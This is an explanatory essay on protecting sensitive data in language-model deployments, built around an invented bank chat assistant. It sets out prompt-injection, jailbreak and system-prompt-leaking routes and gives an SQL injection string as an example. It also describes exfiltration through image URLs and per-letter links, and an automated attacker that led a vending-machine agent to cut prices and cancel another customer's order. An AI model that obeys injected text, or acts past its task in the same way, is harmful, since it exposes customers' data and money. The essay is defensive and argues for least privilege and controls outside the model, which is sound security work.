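# Defence in depth for language model deployments: protecting sensitive data outside the model

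## Where sensitive data sits in a language model deployment

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot look up a customer's balance or move money. Organisations give it those abilities by connecting it to customer databases, document stores, email and payment systems. A deployment consists of the model and the software, data sources, tools and users connected to it. Most of a deployment's sensitive data sits outside the model, often in systems that are older than the model.

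An organisation can protect that data with model-level defences, external controls, or both. Model-level defences (training, instructions in the prompt, or a second model that screens text) rely on a model's judgement. External controls are checks that ordinary software or a person makes, and that the model's output cannot switch off. Defence in depth means using several protections, so that an attacker who gets past one still meets another.

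The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. The 2026 edition ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency" third, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Following a single question through a deployment makes all three risks easier to understand.

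### A customer's question, from login to log

Take an invented retail bank with a chat assistant on its website. A customer types: "Why did the garage charge me twice on Friday?"

The customer has already logged in, so the bank's web server holds a session token and the customer number linked to it. The token is a string that her browser sends with every request, and anyone who steals it can act as her until it expires. Web banking has always carried this risk, and the assistant does not change it. But the bank must now also decide how to pass her identity onward. Ordinary software can carry it, or it can appear as a sentence in the conversation, where anybody could have typed it.

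The bank's software places its own text before the customer's question and sends both to the model. These system instructions, or system prompt, set the assistant's tone and rules and describe the tools it may use. They may also contain fraud thresholds or, in a carelessly built system, a database password. A customer can read them by getting the model to repeat them. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) tested applications on several commercial platforms and found that more than 80% on each leaked system prompt content. About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had written instructions against it. This is not the failure rate of such instructions, because it leaves out applications that didn't leak, but it does show that many of them failed. According to SC Media's summary, OWASP advises developers to assume that users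 can discover the system prompt, to keep credentials out of it, and never to make it the only control on who may do what.

Next, the software searches the bank's files for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The search might find the policy on disputed card payments and the customer's earlier messages, but unless it checks her permissions, it might also find an internal memo or another customer's complaint. Many such systems search using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. OWASP warns that when several client organisations share one index of embeddings, one client may be able to infer things about another's documents even with authentication in place.

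The software now joins everything into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response, including instructions, conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. No other point in the deployment brings so much together. Any of this text can appear in the answer, so the customer may obtain it. If the bank rents its model from a supplier, the supplier's servers also receive the context.

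To find the payments, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. Here the request is for card transactions for one customer number between two dates. If the tool connects to the database through an account that can read every customer's records, a wrong customer number in the request returns another customer's transactions. An agent is a model that makes a series of tool calls towards a goal, choosing each from the results of the last. The bank's assistant is working as an agent if it then uses the transaction list to look up the garage and open a dispute, and an error in an early result can affect a later action.

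The answer appears on the customer's screen. One charge was a deposit, and the garage will release it within days. The answer contains her own data, so it is right to show it to her, provided the person at the keyboard is still the person who logged in.

The system then logs the exchange. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. A full log is a second copy of everything in the context, and support staff, developers and contractors may be able to read it without passing the checks that guard the original database.

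### Five routes by which data escapes

The simplest way for a user to get someone else's data is to ask the model for it. For example, a customer could type another person's account number and request the balance. This takes no technical skill, and it works whenever the model's tool can read all accounts and nothing checks whether the customer owns the one requested.

If the bank has instructed the model to refuse, the same customer may try to persuade it to answer anyway. A jailbreak is a user's own attempt to make the model break its rules, such as by claiming to be a member of staff or inventing a story in which the rules do not apply. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a comparison of web security before and after language models, cites work in which attackers extracted sensitive information from deployed systems by rewording their questions and asking again.

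In a prompt injection, the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, email or web page. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The bank's assistant is exposed in a similar way through its transaction list, because anyone can send the customer a penny and write what they like in the payment reference, which enters the context as part of a tool result. OWASP's definition of prompt injection also includes what users type themselves, but it is still useful to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, because the user is the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim in an indirect injection.

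Data also leaks without an attacker, through ordinary model error. The model may confuse two customers who appear in the same retrieved passage, or enter the wrong customer number in a tool call. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists another case, in which a model repeats identifiers from a record instead of masking them.

Data can also leak through logs and the model's supplier, where the model's behaviour hardly matters. The same framework mentions logs that hold sensitive prompts for longer than the rules allow, and outside suppliers whose use conflicts with customers' consent or with rules on where data may be kept. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) classifies privacy incidents by the model's role, and labels leaks through a compromised provider "Model not directly involved". Its examples include more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's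 Grok that were exposed through public links. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve data from consumers and API customers, including conversations that users had deleted. Enterprise customers with a zero-retention agreement were exempt, so the wording of a bank's supply contract is also a privacy control.

A model can also memorise text from its training data and reproduce it. Mireshghallah and Li surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy and found that 92% dealt with either memorisation or cryptographic protection of chats. A bank can largely prevent memorisation of its customers' records by not training models on them, but it still has to put some of those records in the context to run an account assistant.

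It is hard to establish how often each route is used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten if the ranking were based only on recorded incidents. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the incident count cannot confirm it, because the count would also be low if attacks were rare. For disclosure of sensitive information, practitioners' ranking closely matches the incident record. Typically, users enter sensitive data by accident and it surfaces later in other interactions.

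*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* contrasts conventional leaks, which usually start with a broken access control or a stolen credential, with leaks through a language model. A model can disclose a record while every access control works as configured, because the deployment had permission to read the record and the model then showed it to the wrong person. This contrast applies to most of these routes.

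### Instructions and data in one stream

Jailbreaks and prompt injections both depend on how a model receives text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. *Messages and Special Tokens*, part of a Hugging Face course, explains that the messages in a chat are separate only in the interface. Software joins them into a single prompt before the model processes them, with special tokens marking where each message begins and who sent it.

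Those markers are meant to show how much authority each piece of text has. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a scheme in which system instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should treat tool results as information, never as commands. Developers train models to respect this order, but nothing in the mechanism enforces it.

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in databases, called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A program might look up accounts by pasting whatever a visitor types between the quotation marks of `SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE surname = ''`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is true of every row, so the database returns all the accounts. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends `SELECT * FROM accounts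 WHERE surname = ?`, and the database engine fixes the structure of the command before it fills the placeholder with the visitor's text. The engine then treats whatever the visitor types as a surname to search for.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains why defences against SQL injection do not work for prompt injection. SQL's formal grammar lets a parser distinguish code from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C reaches the same view by looking at the model itself, which predicts the next token from all the tokens so far and has no separate channel for commands.

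Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "send" gets the same vector whether the bank or a stranger wrote it. Imagine an ideal observer who examines one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

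P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred guesses, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

Overlap is certain for the initial vectors. Deeper in the model, where each representation also reflects position and surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving it. Ye and colleagues provide some evidence for this assumption. They trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal state, which marker enclosed a piece of text. They then marked an entire conversation, including the model's own reasoning, as coming from the user. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the classifiers rated the reasoning passages 85% likely to be the model's own thoughts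 and 2% likely to be the user's, which means the style of the text affected the result more than its label did.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) presents a way to train models on explicit tags that separate instructions from data, without changing their architecture. If Pant and colleagues are right, such training can make models confuse the two less often but cannot guarantee that they never will. Their theorem does not cover systems whose design enforces the separation. One such design processes trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, and another blocks untrusted text from influencing certain computations. A bank that buys its model from a supplier cannot build either of these, but it can use a third design, in which software outside the model allows or blocks each tool call.

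### The confused deputy

David C suggests that developers should think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, which Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler then overwrote the billing records, because it had permission to write to that file even though the user did not.

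A component with high privileges is a confused deputy when someone who lacks those privileges induces it to use them on their behalf. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the operators and the user, but could not indicate which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants access to it. The user would pass a capability for the output file with the request, and could not pass one they did not have.

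The bank's assistant is in the same position as the compiler when it has the bank's access to all accounts and acts on a customer's words or a stranger's payment reference. According to David C, one difference is that Tymshare could repair its compiler, but nobody knows how to make a language model immune to confusion. The remaining option is to limit what a confused model can access.

### Controls that do not depend on the program

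Computer security faced a version of this problem half a century ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers whose users had different security clearances. Guarding the perimeter was no help against a malicious user with legitimate access, and the programs such a user ran could not be trusted either. The report's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data or to another program against a list of what its user may do. It has three requirements:

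1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial operating system of the day. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The whole operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. A language model makes a far worse reference monitor, because text in its context can change its behaviour and no one can test its response to every possible text. Anderson also noted that the concept assumes every user is reliably identified, which in the bank's case depends on the login.

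*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. The most important for a language model deployment is least privilege, which means that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. For example, an assistant that answers questions about payments needs to read only one customer's transactions, so it shouldn't be able to read other customers' transactions or send money.

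Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object, so the bank checks the tenth tool call in a conversation the same way as the first. Saltzer and Schroeder add that this requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, so the customer number should come from the login session and never from the model's text.

Fail-safe defaults deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which somebody complains about. If the system instead lists what to forbid, a mistake tends to let people in and may go unnoticed.

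Two of the other principles apply to the bank. Under open design, protection should not depend on attackers' ignorance, which is a reason not to rely on a secret system prompt. Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different parties, as with a safe-deposit box, and rules that require a person to approve a payment derive from it. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, so violating one is a reason to examine a design more closely.

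A buffer overflow is an older flaw in which a program's input spills over in memory and the computer runs it as code. Pant and colleagues count roughly three decades of layered work against it, including compiler checks, randomised memory layouts, processors that block the execution of data, and finally programming languages that rule out the error. Each layer stopped particular kinds of attack, but no single measure ended buffer overflows.

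Applying the old principles to language models can limit what the models are able to do. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The stranger who wrote the payment reference has no right to see the customer's account, so under a strict reading, the assistant would lose access to it as soon as it had read her transaction list. It could not then look up anything more about the garage.

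## Whether the model can be the only barrier

A bank that finds this rule too burdensome might instead leave the assistant's access as it is and look for a model that ignores instructions in payment references. That would have been reckless in 2025, but models have since become much harder to manipulate. In some tests attackers now almost never succeed, so the plan is worth checking against the evidence.

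### The argument against relying on the model

The argument has four steps:

1. A language model does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data.
2. Attackers can try many times and revise their attempts.
3. Some of those attempts will therefore succeed.
4. The organisation should therefore treat everything the model can reach as something an attacker can reach.

David C advises developers to assume that, if a model can call tools, prompt injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. The bank should therefore work out what a stranger could read and change using the assistant's database connection.

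David C concludes that designers should concentrate more on ordinary software that limits what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model. Training models and marking untrusted text are still worth doing. Filters that block known attack phrases are weaker, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. David C also tells buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Some risk always remains, and someone in the organisation has to decide whether to accept it. If the system's security cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

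The first step concerns how models work, and better training does not change it. The third step is weaker than it looks, because the lack of a guarantee does not show that attacks will succeed in practice. That depends on how models perform under attack.

### From fixed attacks to adaptive ones

Early tests ran a fixed list of prewritten attacks against each model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google DeepMind, says these tests had lost their value by mid-2025 because the attacks no longer worked on leading models. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve popular defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker revises based on how the defended system responds. Attack success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. Another group used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial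 and error, to build a model that successfully attacked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5.

Those models and defences are now out of date, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about models on sale today. A test still has to let the attacker adapt, because a defence that stops every known attack may fail against the next one.

Human attackers can adapt too. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which participants try to hijack models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on one that tested indirect injection against agents. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Gray Swan builds benchmarks from the attacks that worked, and developers quote the results in system cards, the safety and capability reports they publish with new models.

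### What repetition does to a success rate

A low success rate for one attempt may be little comfort if the attacker can make hundreds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The attacker fails overall only if all k attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula can be checked against results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to the model's system card, Gray Swan picked attacks that had already worked on several models, then measured success after one, ten and a hundred attempts. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the rates from Anthropic's launch chart as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0%, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*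 gives the same figures. With p at 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% after a hundred, which is far too high.

The same thing happens in later tests. The table applies the formula to results that Anthropic published for three models.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
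| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (2025) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan (2025) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (2026) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard to attack. If instead each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios in the Opus 4.5 test and no chance in the rest, the average success rate for a single attempt would still be 4.7%. The attacker would succeed in 34% of scenarios within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, which almost matches the measured rates. Other mixtures would fit as well. Attempts may also be related, because an attacker who retries with similar text will tend to fail for the same reason. Either way, the measured rates at ten and a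 hundred attempts cannot come from equally hard scenarios and independent attempts.

The last row of the table shows how much attack success rates can differ between scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface, with 200 attempts at each. The overall rate of 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them came in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about once in 13 attempts.

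The bank therefore cannot apply a published average to its own assistant. Its assistant may resemble the 13 scenarios that held or the one that failed, and only a test of the assistant itself could show which. If it resembles the one that failed, an attacker has an even chance of success after nine attempts.

### The case for relying on the model

The strongest evidence for trusting a model comes from the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan built with developers and the two governments' testing bodies. The attacks are designed to cause serious harm, including theft of private data and unintended payments. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, was 5.5%.

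Claude Fable 5.1 did better still. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (September 2026) reports an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts on an enlarged benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Most successful attacks came when the model was operating a graphical interface. The rate was 0.0% in the scenarios where it called tools, which are the closest to the bank's assistant.

Attack success rates vary widely between models. In the July test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, ten times the rate for Opus 5. In September, the lowest rate for a model from another developer was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A bank that has decided to use an assistant can therefore reduce its risk by choosing its model carefully, whatever else it does.

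The scores are less stable than they look, however. Opus 5's score rose from 2.0% to 4.8% on the enlarged benchmark, though Anthropic had also changed the set-up so that some coding requests went to Opus 4.8. More importantly, the benchmark's attacks came from competitions against other models. Anthropic says that models used in those competitions typically score worse, because the attacks often fit them closely, and it leaves those models out of its comparison. So 1.0% is the success rate for attacks that had worked on other models. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself would probably do better.

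In an Anthropic evaluation, professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios in which Opus 5 used a web browser, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, and with the model reasoning at length before it acted, at least one attack succeeded in 11 scenarios. With a feature called auto mode, none succeeded. In auto mode, probes inspect tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them, and a classifier (a program trained to sort inputs into categories) blocks tool calls that look dangerous.

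The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats the zero as a major result, partly because OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. However, if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of all such tasks, zero failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. Auto mode is also part of Anthropic's own products, so a bank that builds its own assistant on the same model cannot assume it has the same protection. Both checks rely on trained judgement, so they are model-level defences too. The result is good evidence for using several of these defences together, but it does not show that the model is sufficient without them.

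In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan, failed in every computer-use scenario against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. By July 2026, Shade was succeeding in 7 of 14 such scenarios against the later Opus 4.8, under the same attempt limit.

OpenAI has tried to make progress less dependent on human attackers. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. In each round, the attacker changes one tool result, or a few files, that a defending model will read during a task. The attacker earns a reward if its attack succeeds, and the defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes the task. Each side therefore has to improve as the other does. This training took about as much computing power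 as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

The training worked well by several measures. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from Gray Swan's 2025 competition, which they had kept out of training, and GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from that competition, after they corrected one grading error. On harder material, such as GPT-Red's strongest attacks and types of task not used in training, resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

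OpenAI's figure of less than 4% is an average over attempts, whereas the 20.0% that Anthropic reports for GPT-5.6 Sol is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. For a single attempt, Anthropic reports 3.1%. The attacks and scenarios differ, but the two companies' results are much closer than a comparison of 4% with 20.0% would imply. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, and failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. A payment reference reaches the bank's assistant in the second way.

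### How well the tests match real attackers

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are unusually easy for the attacker, who can refine attacks on the test scenarios themselves and try each scenario many times. Real attackers usually don't know how the target system works, and every failed attempt could expose them. Similarly, David C argues that an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can serve as an early warning.

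Willison (2026) discusses some evidence from outside the laboratory, a public assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts to break it. If future attempts resembled these, their success rate would very likely be below 0.05%, but Willison objects that someone could try a more sophisticated approach. In November 2025 he did not think training models to resist injection was the way forward. By June 2026 he accepted that such training appeared to make attacks much harder, but he still advised against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

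The bank's assistant is also easier to study than Anthropic assumes. Anyone who opens an account can use the same assistant as every other customer and see how it responds. An attacker's failed attempts on their own account may look like ordinary confusion, and they don't have to approach a victim until they find an attack that works.

An injection can reach many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which can compromise every agent that summarises it. Similarly, an attacker could put an injection in the reference of a one-penny payment and send it to a thousand of a bank's customers for £10. Because these customers all use the same assistant software, an injection that fails against it will probably fail for most of them, while one that works may work for most of them. A low average success rate is therefore compatible with a small chance of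 a very large loss.

GPT-Red's attack on a working business shows that an attacker does not always need inside knowledge. The target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, setting prices, ordering stock and dealing with customers. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals, all of which it achieved. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is one system, and a vending machine has less protection than a bank, but the agent had the kind of tools that a bank might want to give its assistant.

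### Google DeepMind's stronger attacker

Kurakin and colleagues investigated whether near-perfect scores meant that prompt injection was solved. Less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team suspected that a better attacker would get different results, so they built a new attacker and 100 new invented scenarios.

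In each scenario, the model has tools from two unrelated fields, and the user's request needs only one of them. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, while the attacker wants the model to record vital signs in a health tracker. The attacker can add text to the last tool result before the model's next step. An attempt counts as a success only if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the right details.

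The attacker was a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test up to 20 candidate attacks, so the group could test up to 320 per scenario. The agents received a score for each candidate, shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. The researchers switched off the protections that Google normally runs outside its Gemini models, so the results describe those models without them. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted attacks by agents using Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker in the study.

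| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted the full 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A bank might choose one so that customers' records never leave its own servers. That would remove the risk of a leak at the model's supplier, but these results suggest that almost any determined attacker could defeat the model.

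For Gemini 4 Argon, extra attempts helped the attacker more than the repetition formula predicts. The attacker broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. A constant success rate would have given 26% by 320 attempts, or less if some scenarios were harder to break than others, so later attempts were probably better than earlier ones. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be partly chance, but it is what one would expect from agents that learn as they go.

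Letting the attacking agents learn from one scenario to the next had a larger effect. In the main tests, the agents began with a fixed library of strategies that had worked before, and Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the first 150 attempts in 34% of scenarios. When the library started empty and grew after each success, the figure fell to 5%.

The attacker's ability also mattered. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario of the main comparison. Open-weight attackers broke it in at most 3% of scenarios. This is reassuring for a bank that uses a leading model, because few attackers today can match the attacker that broke it more often. The researchers also ran Gemini without its safety classifiers, which a criminal using Google's public service could not simply turn off.

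That advantage may shrink as attackers get better models. Kurakin and colleagues compared five attacking models and found that the best at prompt injection was also by far the best at exploiting software flaws. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but if the two skills go together, models will get better at prompt injection as their general security skills improve, and those are improving quickly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

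### Why the figures are hard to compare

In the DeepMind study, 34% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 320 attempts worked, and the attacker's goals were harmless. It does not mean that a third of attempts to steal data from Gemini 4 Argon would succeed. A model may resist an injection because it treats the text as having no authority, or because it detects that the requested action, such as sending passwords to a stranger, is dangerous. In most tests, it passes either way. Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals, such as recording someone's vital signs, so that their test would measure only whether the model follows instructions in text that it should treat as information.

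How well Gemini 3.6 Flash resists attacks can depend heavily on the set-up. It resisted in only 1% of scenarios in the main test. In a separate comparison, Kurakin and colleagues left Google's protections outside the model on and used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, an older benchmark with openly malicious goals. The attacker, a weaker model (GLM-5.3) with only 25 attempts per scenario, succeeded in just 6. Because all of these conditions changed together, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from the goals.

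For some deployments, the harmless goals may be more realistic. Kurakin and colleagues cite an example in which an agent lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. The bank faces a simpler version, because a request for card transactions looks the same whether it contains the right customer number or somebody else's. A model trained to recognise dangerous actions may not flag it, because the danger depends on who is asking, which the request does not show.

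The study also leaves out Claude and GPT models, so it cannot show whether Fable 5.1 would have done better than Gemini 4 Argon against the same attacker. It shows that a model can pass a test based on human attacks and still fail often against a stronger automated attacker. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should perhaps not rely only on hardening the model.

### What the bank can leave to the model

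Given the evidence, the argument's third step should be stated more carefully. Most attacks on the best models fail, and some deployments may withstand every attacker they actually face. But nobody can yet set a reliable upper limit on how often attacks on the bank's assistant will succeed, especially future attacks. That uncertainty is enough to support the fourth step if a single successful attack would be serious enough.

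The harm a successful attack can do depends on what the assistant can access. Suppose the bank switches to a better model, and the success rate per attempt falls from 1% to 0.1%. An attacker now needs 1,000 attempts on average instead of 100, which gives the bank more time to notice. But if the assistant's database account can read every customer's records, one successful attempt can still expose all of them. Even a model that resisted every attack could enter the wrong customer number by mistake.

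The bank could reasonably let the model be the only barrier in an assistant that answers questions from the bank's published list of fees. A successful attack might produce an embarrassing answer, but the assistant has no private records to reveal. An assistant that reads one customer's transactions puts that customer's privacy at risk, and a model that resists attacks reduces that risk but does not limit it. David C's conclusion about uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk would apply to an assistant that could send money from any account with no check outside the model. The bank should narrow what that assistant can do, or not deploy it.

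## Deciding what the model may read and do

Before the bank can restrict the assistant, it needs an inventory of what the assistant could do. For each task, the inventory lists the data the model would read, who could have written that data, the actions available, and the worst an attacker could do with the same tools. David C advises developers to assume this worst case.

### The bank's inventory

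Suppose the bank wants its assistant to answer questions about balances and payments, change postal addresses, refund fees and read emails from customers. The table describes the first proposal, in which the assistant uses one database account that can read and edit every customer's record.

| Task | Data the model reads | Who could have written it | Actions available | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
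| Answer balance questions | Chat messages, balances, transactions with payment references | Whoever is logged in, the bank, anyone who has paid the customer | Look up any account, reply in the chat | A stranger reads every customer's balance and payments |
| Change a postal address | Chat messages, current address | Whoever is logged in, the bank | Edit the address on any record | New bank cards go to a thief's address |
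| Refund fees | Chat messages, fee history, refund policy | Whoever is logged in, the bank | Credit any amount to any account | A thief credits their own account until someone notices |
| Read customer emails | Emails, attachments, the sender's record | Anyone with an email account, the bank | Look up any record, reply by email | A stranger receives any customer's records by email |

The column for authors is the easiest to get wrong, because outsiders may have written text in a company's own database. Willison (2026) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated on Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. They typed instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Salesforce's AI agent about the enquiry, the agent put other people's email addresses into the web address of an image, and loading the image sent those email addresses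 to the researchers' server. The bank should therefore record who could have written each field, whichever system stores it.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests another useful entry, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing an agent can do before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. If the assistant drafts emails and a member of staff sends them, the maximum completed effect still includes reading a customer's records but no longer includes sending them to a stranger. OpenAI warns, however, that approving the email does not stop data leaving by another permitted route.

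The inventory needs updating whenever a tool changes, since an update can add a write action to a tool that could only read. It also needs an entry for the tasks in combination, because if all four tasks share a context, an instruction in an email could trigger the refund tool. Three published rules offer quick ways to judge such combinations.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent all three of the following:

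- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

An attacker can steal data through a model that has access to private data, reads content the attacker can tamper with, and can send data to an external channel. The attacker hides an instruction in the content, and the model follows it by fetching the private data and sending it out through the channel. Removing any one of these three capabilities prevents this attack.

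Willison thinks the external channel is usually the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach, using fixed software to limit outgoing network requests. But such channels are easy to overlook. For example, data can leave when an image loads or when the user clicks a link.

A model can leak data even through a restricted channel. The web-fetching tool in Anthropic's Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or it came from a search or a page already opened. This was meant to stop a prompt injection from making the model write private data into a new address. Ayush Paul got around this restriction with a web page that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. He included instructions for the model to spell out the user's name by following the links, so he could read the name from the sequence of requests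 to his server. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches.

The trifecta is too lax for an assistant that can change things. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection* that it covers only data theft. An injection could change a customer's postal address without sending any data out.

The rule may also be too strict if models can now safely have all three capabilities. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have titled the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could catch an attack in which a software package's test instructions include downloading a second, malicious package. As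 with Anthropic's browser test, zero successes do not prove that attacks always fail, and the 720 attempts covered only 72 scenarios. The test covered coding agents, so it is weak evidence for dropping the rule at a bank.

### The Agents Rule of Two

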